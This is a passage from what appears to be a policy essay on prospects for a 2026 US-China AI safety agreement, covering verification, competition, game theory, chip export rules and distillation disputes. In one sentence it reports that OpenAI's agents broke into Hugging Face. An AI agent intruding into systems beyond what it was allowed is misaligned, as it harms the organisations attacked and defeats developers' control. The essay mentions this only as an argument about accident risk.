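The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. Neither side would have to verify anything, as with the exchanges that MacCarthy and Schonander want. The incident channel could also prevent a misunderstanding, even though nobody can check that every incident gets reported. The Asia Society considers the dialogue vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security, so demanding inspectors at the outset might end it.

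The current state of verification technology favours a first step that does not depend on full verification. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a forum writer who disclaims expertise, judges that the technical tools are still not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Hardly anyone would accept those measures just to enforce a duty to test models.

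The two sides of this dispute disagree partly because they have different promises in mind. An exchange of test methods needs no verification. A duty to test needs some, but a country gains little by breaking it, so tests of released models, whistleblower protections and existing intelligence agencies might deter most violations. A duty to hold back a valuable model, or to limit training, needs far better evidence than either government can collect now. The United States and China could first agree to the promises that are easier to verify, as long as neither bases its defence plans on them.

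The two countries could also start joint work on verification before they need it. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but it took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed how to check it. In an equivalent experiment for AI, teams from both countries might try to fool the sensors monitoring a rack of chips in a third country. The chips could run an open-weight model, which neither side would need to keep secret.

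## Whether competition rules out an agreement

Even a joint experiment on one rack of chips needs two governments that want it to work, and each of them also wants its own companies to come out ahead. The argument that this rivalry leaves no room for a safety baseline has three premises:

1. Safety duties slow down the side that keeps them.
2. The other side will cheat, or will use the time to catch up.
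3. A lead in AI is worth more than the risk the duties would remove.

A government that accepted all three claims should refuse even a well-drafted agreement. American leaders and commentators have asserted each of them, though usually one at a time.

### How American leaders make the argument

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei urged the industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether it should. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also thought that winning would help deal with the risks. The next day, Chitwood's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (2026) reported his view that AI needed no other guardrail.

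Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before meeting Xi, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (both quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

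Others in Washington put the point more mildly. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge to China would threaten national security. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

These statements do not amount to refusing an agreement. Trump objects to rules that would slow American companies and to global bodies that would write them. A short bilateral text on testing need not slow companies or involve a global body, which may be why he could reject global regulation and speak well of "minimum guardrails" on the same day. According to Beijing's account of the September talks, he said the two countries should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". But *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026)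 notes that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted Congress to help slow the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed such calls as overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest has some basis, since a few rich companies can most easily afford the heavy testing that Anthropic and OpenAI recommend. But a test that finds a dangerous ability is useful regardless of who proposed it.

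### Bessent's claim that a lead makes talks possible

Bessent has cited the American lead in AI as a reason to talk. In May he told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead", in an interview reproduced by *China Economy* (2026). Reuters reporter David Lawder added that Bessent did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading. *Scoop*, by Curi and Caputo (2026) for Axios, reported that Bessent again mentioned the lead and the talks together in September.

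A US lead may make an agreement easier to reach, because a government that is ahead can better tolerate a delay, and one that is behind may want rules for models it cannot yet match. But the lead is a weak explanation of the timing, since the United States was also ahead between May 2024 and May 2026, when the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that concern rose in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 and it showed unprecedented hacking ability. Bessent himself gave a different explanation in October, when he said that the Chinese had become more interested after realising how powerful their own open models were.

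Nobody can yet test whether a lead is necessary, because China has not had one. If Bessent is right that it is, Washington has a reason to settle the terms while it is still ahead.

Bessent's plan for using the lead was less promising. In May he wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had already warned that China would not accept rules made that way. By 10 November, according to The Straits Times, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, an approach closer to what Cai wanted.

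### What safety duties cost

Testing costs little money. The American testing centre, CAISI, completed more than 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026. If its budget was $10 million a year and all of it went to testing, each evaluation cost about $440,000. This excludes what developers spent preparing models and answering questions, but even several times that amount would be small for a company with a research budget above $1 billion.

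Time matters more. Trump's June order lets the government see a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The latest estimate is from 2026, when the British AI Security Institute put open models about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. It could be too high if a Chinese company has a closed model stronger than the open ones, or too low because American companies keep their strongest models internal.

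If only American developers waited 30 days for testing before each release, but kept working on the next model in the meantime, a five-month lead would shrink to four months and stay there. If Chinese developers waited as well, it would remain five. The delay accumulates only if work stops during the tests. A company that built four models a year, using each to help build the next, would lose four months every year if it had to wait 30 days before using each one internally. Requiring tests before internal use therefore covers more of the danger but can cause much longer delays, so negotiators would have to let some research continue under supervision during the tests.

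Safety tests are expensive mainly when a model fails, because the developer may lose months of sales while it withholds the model or rebuilds its safeguards. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which suggests that a leading company can survive a delay. However, this is only one chief executive's statement, and a delay the company chooses is easier to bear than one a rival government can insist on.

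The first premise is therefore true of a requirement to hold back dangerous models but mostly false of a requirement to test them. China's experience supports this. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that years of compulsory registration had not dramatically slowed Chinese developers.

### Cheating and catching up

The R Street Institute holds the second premise most clearly, arguing that a compliant AI programme looks the same as one that breaks a treaty. How far this is true depends on what the treaty requires, and outsiders can check released models much better than internal ones.

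The worry about catching up has little to do with a bilateral baseline. The British institute's estimate of the gap has fallen by two to three months since the start of 2025, although no agreement between the United States and China required American developers to test anything during that time. Better training methods, more computing power and perhaps copying can all close a gap without safety rules.

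A baseline could still favour one side if its duties fell more heavily on the other, so it matters which side publishes model weights and which holds the most valuable secrets. The argument that competition rules out an agreement is also stronger for a cap on training, because a country that secretly ignored the cap could overtake one that complied.

### What a lead is worth

Bessent gave the strongest argument for the third premise on 20 November. According to AsiaOne, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Events in the spring partly support him. Mythos exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair their software. The American lead gave the banks time to do this before criminals had a similar model.

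But a five-month lead gives defenders only about five months to prepare, and smaller banks may need longer. It also does not protect against an accident with the leader's own model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the United States was ahead. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them in its defence, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

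"Whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that the race has an end. If the two countries stay a few months apart for years, the leader gets better products and some military advantage, but no final victory. The claim would be much stronger if AI began to improve itself so fast that a lead of months became impossible to close. But that would also make losing control of a model more likely and harder to reverse, so both a lead and safety would become more valuable, and Trump's remark covers only the lead.

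### The shared interest in stopping criminals and terrorists

Keeping a dangerous ability from a ransomware gang does not reduce either country's lead. Bessent made this an aim of the talks in May. In September, according to Beijing, Xi told Trump they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Xiao calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She suggests that the governments agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, and on voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled hacking that neither would accept.

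Each country has its own interest in safeguards because part of the harm from skipping them falls on the country that skips them. This weakens the argument that competition rules out an agreement. If a Chinese developer publishes a model that can break into hospital networks, criminals can use it against hospitals in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago.

The two states do not fully share this interest. Both employ hackers who would like the same abilities, and a government may be slow to act against criminals who attack only its rival. Delangue's experience adds a complication, because a safeguard that blocks every request about an intrusion also blocks requests from the people trying to stop it. A rule on hacking would need an exception for security teams whose identity the developer has checked.

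### A game with two players

In a simple game that combines these facts, each government decides whether to adopt safety standards without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a country, counting both its safety and its competitive position.

| | China adopts | China skips |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts** | 4 for each | 0 for the United States, 3 for China |
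| **United States skips** | 3 for the United States, 0 for China | 2 for each |

Let p be the chance that the other side adopts. Adopting is then worth 4p on average, and skipping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Adopting pays if

4p > 2 + p, so p > 2/3

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both governments prefer joint adoption, but each should adopt the standards only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too. A government that is only 60% confident should still skip them. Fear alone can therefore prevent an agreement that both want, and anything that raises confidence above two thirds, such as a public law or a record of kept promises, can make the agreement possible.

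If the payoff for skipping alone is 5 instead of 3, a country gains more by skipping alone than by joining in. Skipping is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from adopting for any probability p. Both countries therefore skip and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by adopting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it because each side should skip even if it is certain that the other will adopt.

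Several facts decide which game the two countries are in:

- **The gain from skipping alone.** It is small if the standard costs a month's delay, and large if it means withholding a leading model for half a year.
- **The harm that comes back.** The more a country's own unsafe models endanger its own people, the less it gains by skipping.
- **The value of adopting alone.** If a lone adopter got 2.5 instead of 0, adopting would be better whatever the other side did. Keeping test agents off the public internet is probably a duty of this kind.
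- **The chance of being caught in time.** Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the adopter discovers the other's breach early enough to drop its own standards, which leaves both with 2. The skipper's 5 falls to an average of 3, the adopter's 0 rises to 4/3, and adopting pays once p exceeds 0.4.

A duty to test released models probably creates a stag hunt, or a game in which cooperation is even easier, because testing requires little sacrifice and both sides can check much of it. A duty to withhold the best model looks more like a prisoner's dilemma.

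The outcome also depends on what each government believes the numbers are. A government that took "whoever wins AI wins" literally would replace the 5 with a much larger number. If that number were 50, the chance of catching a breach in time would have to exceed 96% before adopting could be the better choice. If Washington believed the number was 5 while Beijing believed it was 3, Washington would skip, and Beijing would have to skip too once it understood that Washington would.

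### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, effective immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify the end users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)). The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models (CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)).

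China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded the next day by accusing Washington of unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries and acting against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

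The controls make an agreement harder because a government whose developers cannot buy the best chips will look closely at any further duty that might slow them. But the rule could produce evidence useful for verification, since an inspector would also want to know who a data centre's end users are. That benefit may not last, because the rule will reveal less if Chinese companies switch to their own chips. Bessent said in November that they had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply.

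### Distillation

American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and surprised Silicon Valley with how close it came to the best American models. Xiao writes that Bessent then floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". On the Chinese side, a government database of software flaws listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally.

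Distillation matters for safety because a copy may gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards. But the complaint is mainly about property and competition, and it is hard to settle because the evidence is in the account records of American companies, which Chinese officials have no reason to take on trust. A baseline could avoid the question of guilt by applying the same tests to every model, however its developer made it.

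### China's export controls and its support for open models

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

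The draft gives Beijing something to trade against American chip controls and shows that Chinese officials accept the principle of keeping dangerous tools from third parties. But it could hinder joint testing, because if American evaluators ran an unreleased Chinese model on their own computers, that might count as deployment overseas. An agreement would probably need an exemption for official tests.

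The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, so it would leave China's policy on open models largely unchanged. That policy has diplomatic as well as commercial value. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, presenting it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A strict rule on open weights would therefore inconvenience China's developers and also require Beijing to explain the rule to governments it had promised access.

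Before the September summit, Bessent said he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed-weight models, so China had at least not refused to discuss the subject.

### The Chinese suspicion of safety talk

In Beijing, many of these disputes look like parts of one US policy of using security and safety to hold back a competitor. Xiao writes that the United States says it wants to discuss shared risks, but increasingly treats China's frontier AI as a strategic threat and keeps adding sanctions and export controls. In September, China's foreign ministry pushed back against American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering". Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other".

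American statements partly support this suspicion. The stated aim of the November chip rule is to impede Chinese training. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended the AI dialogue in July as a way to see where China was going and understand its vulnerabilities, and spoke of how to "exploit" them. A Chinese official who read that would be cautious about exchanging test results.

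A government can fear a dangerous model and also want its rival to have fewer chips, so its interest in competing does not mean that safety is a pretext. The Commerce Department cut off public access to Anthropic's models in June, and Amodei and Altman want to slow their own companies along with everyone else's. Beijing can judge a proposal by whether it binds American and Chinese developers equally, which matters more than the motives behind it.

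Xiao also criticises her own side. Beijing has asked for technical substance instead of politics, but it had not published an agenda or objectives for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

The two governments are closer on a slowdown than they sound. China's foreign ministry has dismissed the idea much as Trump has, which slightly strengthens his claim in September that China shared his position. Competition seems to rule out a limit on development for now, because neither government wants one. It does not seem to rule out a minimum standard for testing, since Bessent has already said he expects the two countries to exchange testing methods.

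### Separate talks or one bargain

The two governments could negotiate safety separately from trade and technology, or negotiate them all together. Bessent favours separate talks. The American side kept chip controls out of the September talks on incidents, and in November Bessent said the understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

The Shenzhen summit was a small test of this approach. In September, Xiao had asked both sides to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but Washington issued a new chip rule shortly before the summit. Beijing protested, but the leaders still met three days later, and Trump spoke afterwards of minimum guardrails. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. This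 shows that a summit can go ahead despite a new chip rule. It is weaker evidence about technical talks, which a government can cancel more easily than a summit, as China did with the military maritime talks in 2022.

The main weakness of keeping safety talks separate from chip controls is that they can produce only promises that would benefit both sides even without a concession on chips. Looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September, and safety talks alone cannot give him that. Suppose a strict baseline were worth +3 to the United States and −1 to China, because it restricted open models. China would refuse it. Adding chip relief worth +4 to China and −2 to the United States would leave the United States with +1 and China with +3, so both could accept. But if Washington valued the relief at −4, the package would be worth −1 to the United States and the deal would fail.

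That second estimate is probably closer to Washington's view. More chips would help Chinese developers close the gap, the outcome Trump, Johnson and Bessent most want to avoid. Congress might not allow the trade either. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China.

Linking a safety agreement to other issues also makes it vulnerable to disputes over those issues. If the United States eased chip controls in exchange for a testing duty, a later chip rule would give China a reason to stop testing. Trump has suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. If that is right, officials already weigh chip enforcement against the wider relationship,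 and a formal link would make AI safety part of the same calculation.

The better division is probably between measures that benefit both countries and duties that fall mainly on one. Both countries benefit from incident warnings, exchanges of test methods and rules for containing agents during tests, so the governments can keep these out of the trade talks and agree to continue them during disputes. A duty that falls mainly on one side needs something in return. Another safety duty is the safest thing to offer, because a quarrel over tariffs would not automatically undo the exchange. An example is stronger protection for unpublished American weights in return for limits on the most dangerous open models.

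It will be difficult to keep AI separate from trade at the December meeting in Miami. Reuters expected the meeting to deal with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January, although BigGo Finance had reported that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to keep the truce. Bessent and He Lifeng each handle both subjects for their governments, so they are best placed to keep them apart but also most tempted to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.
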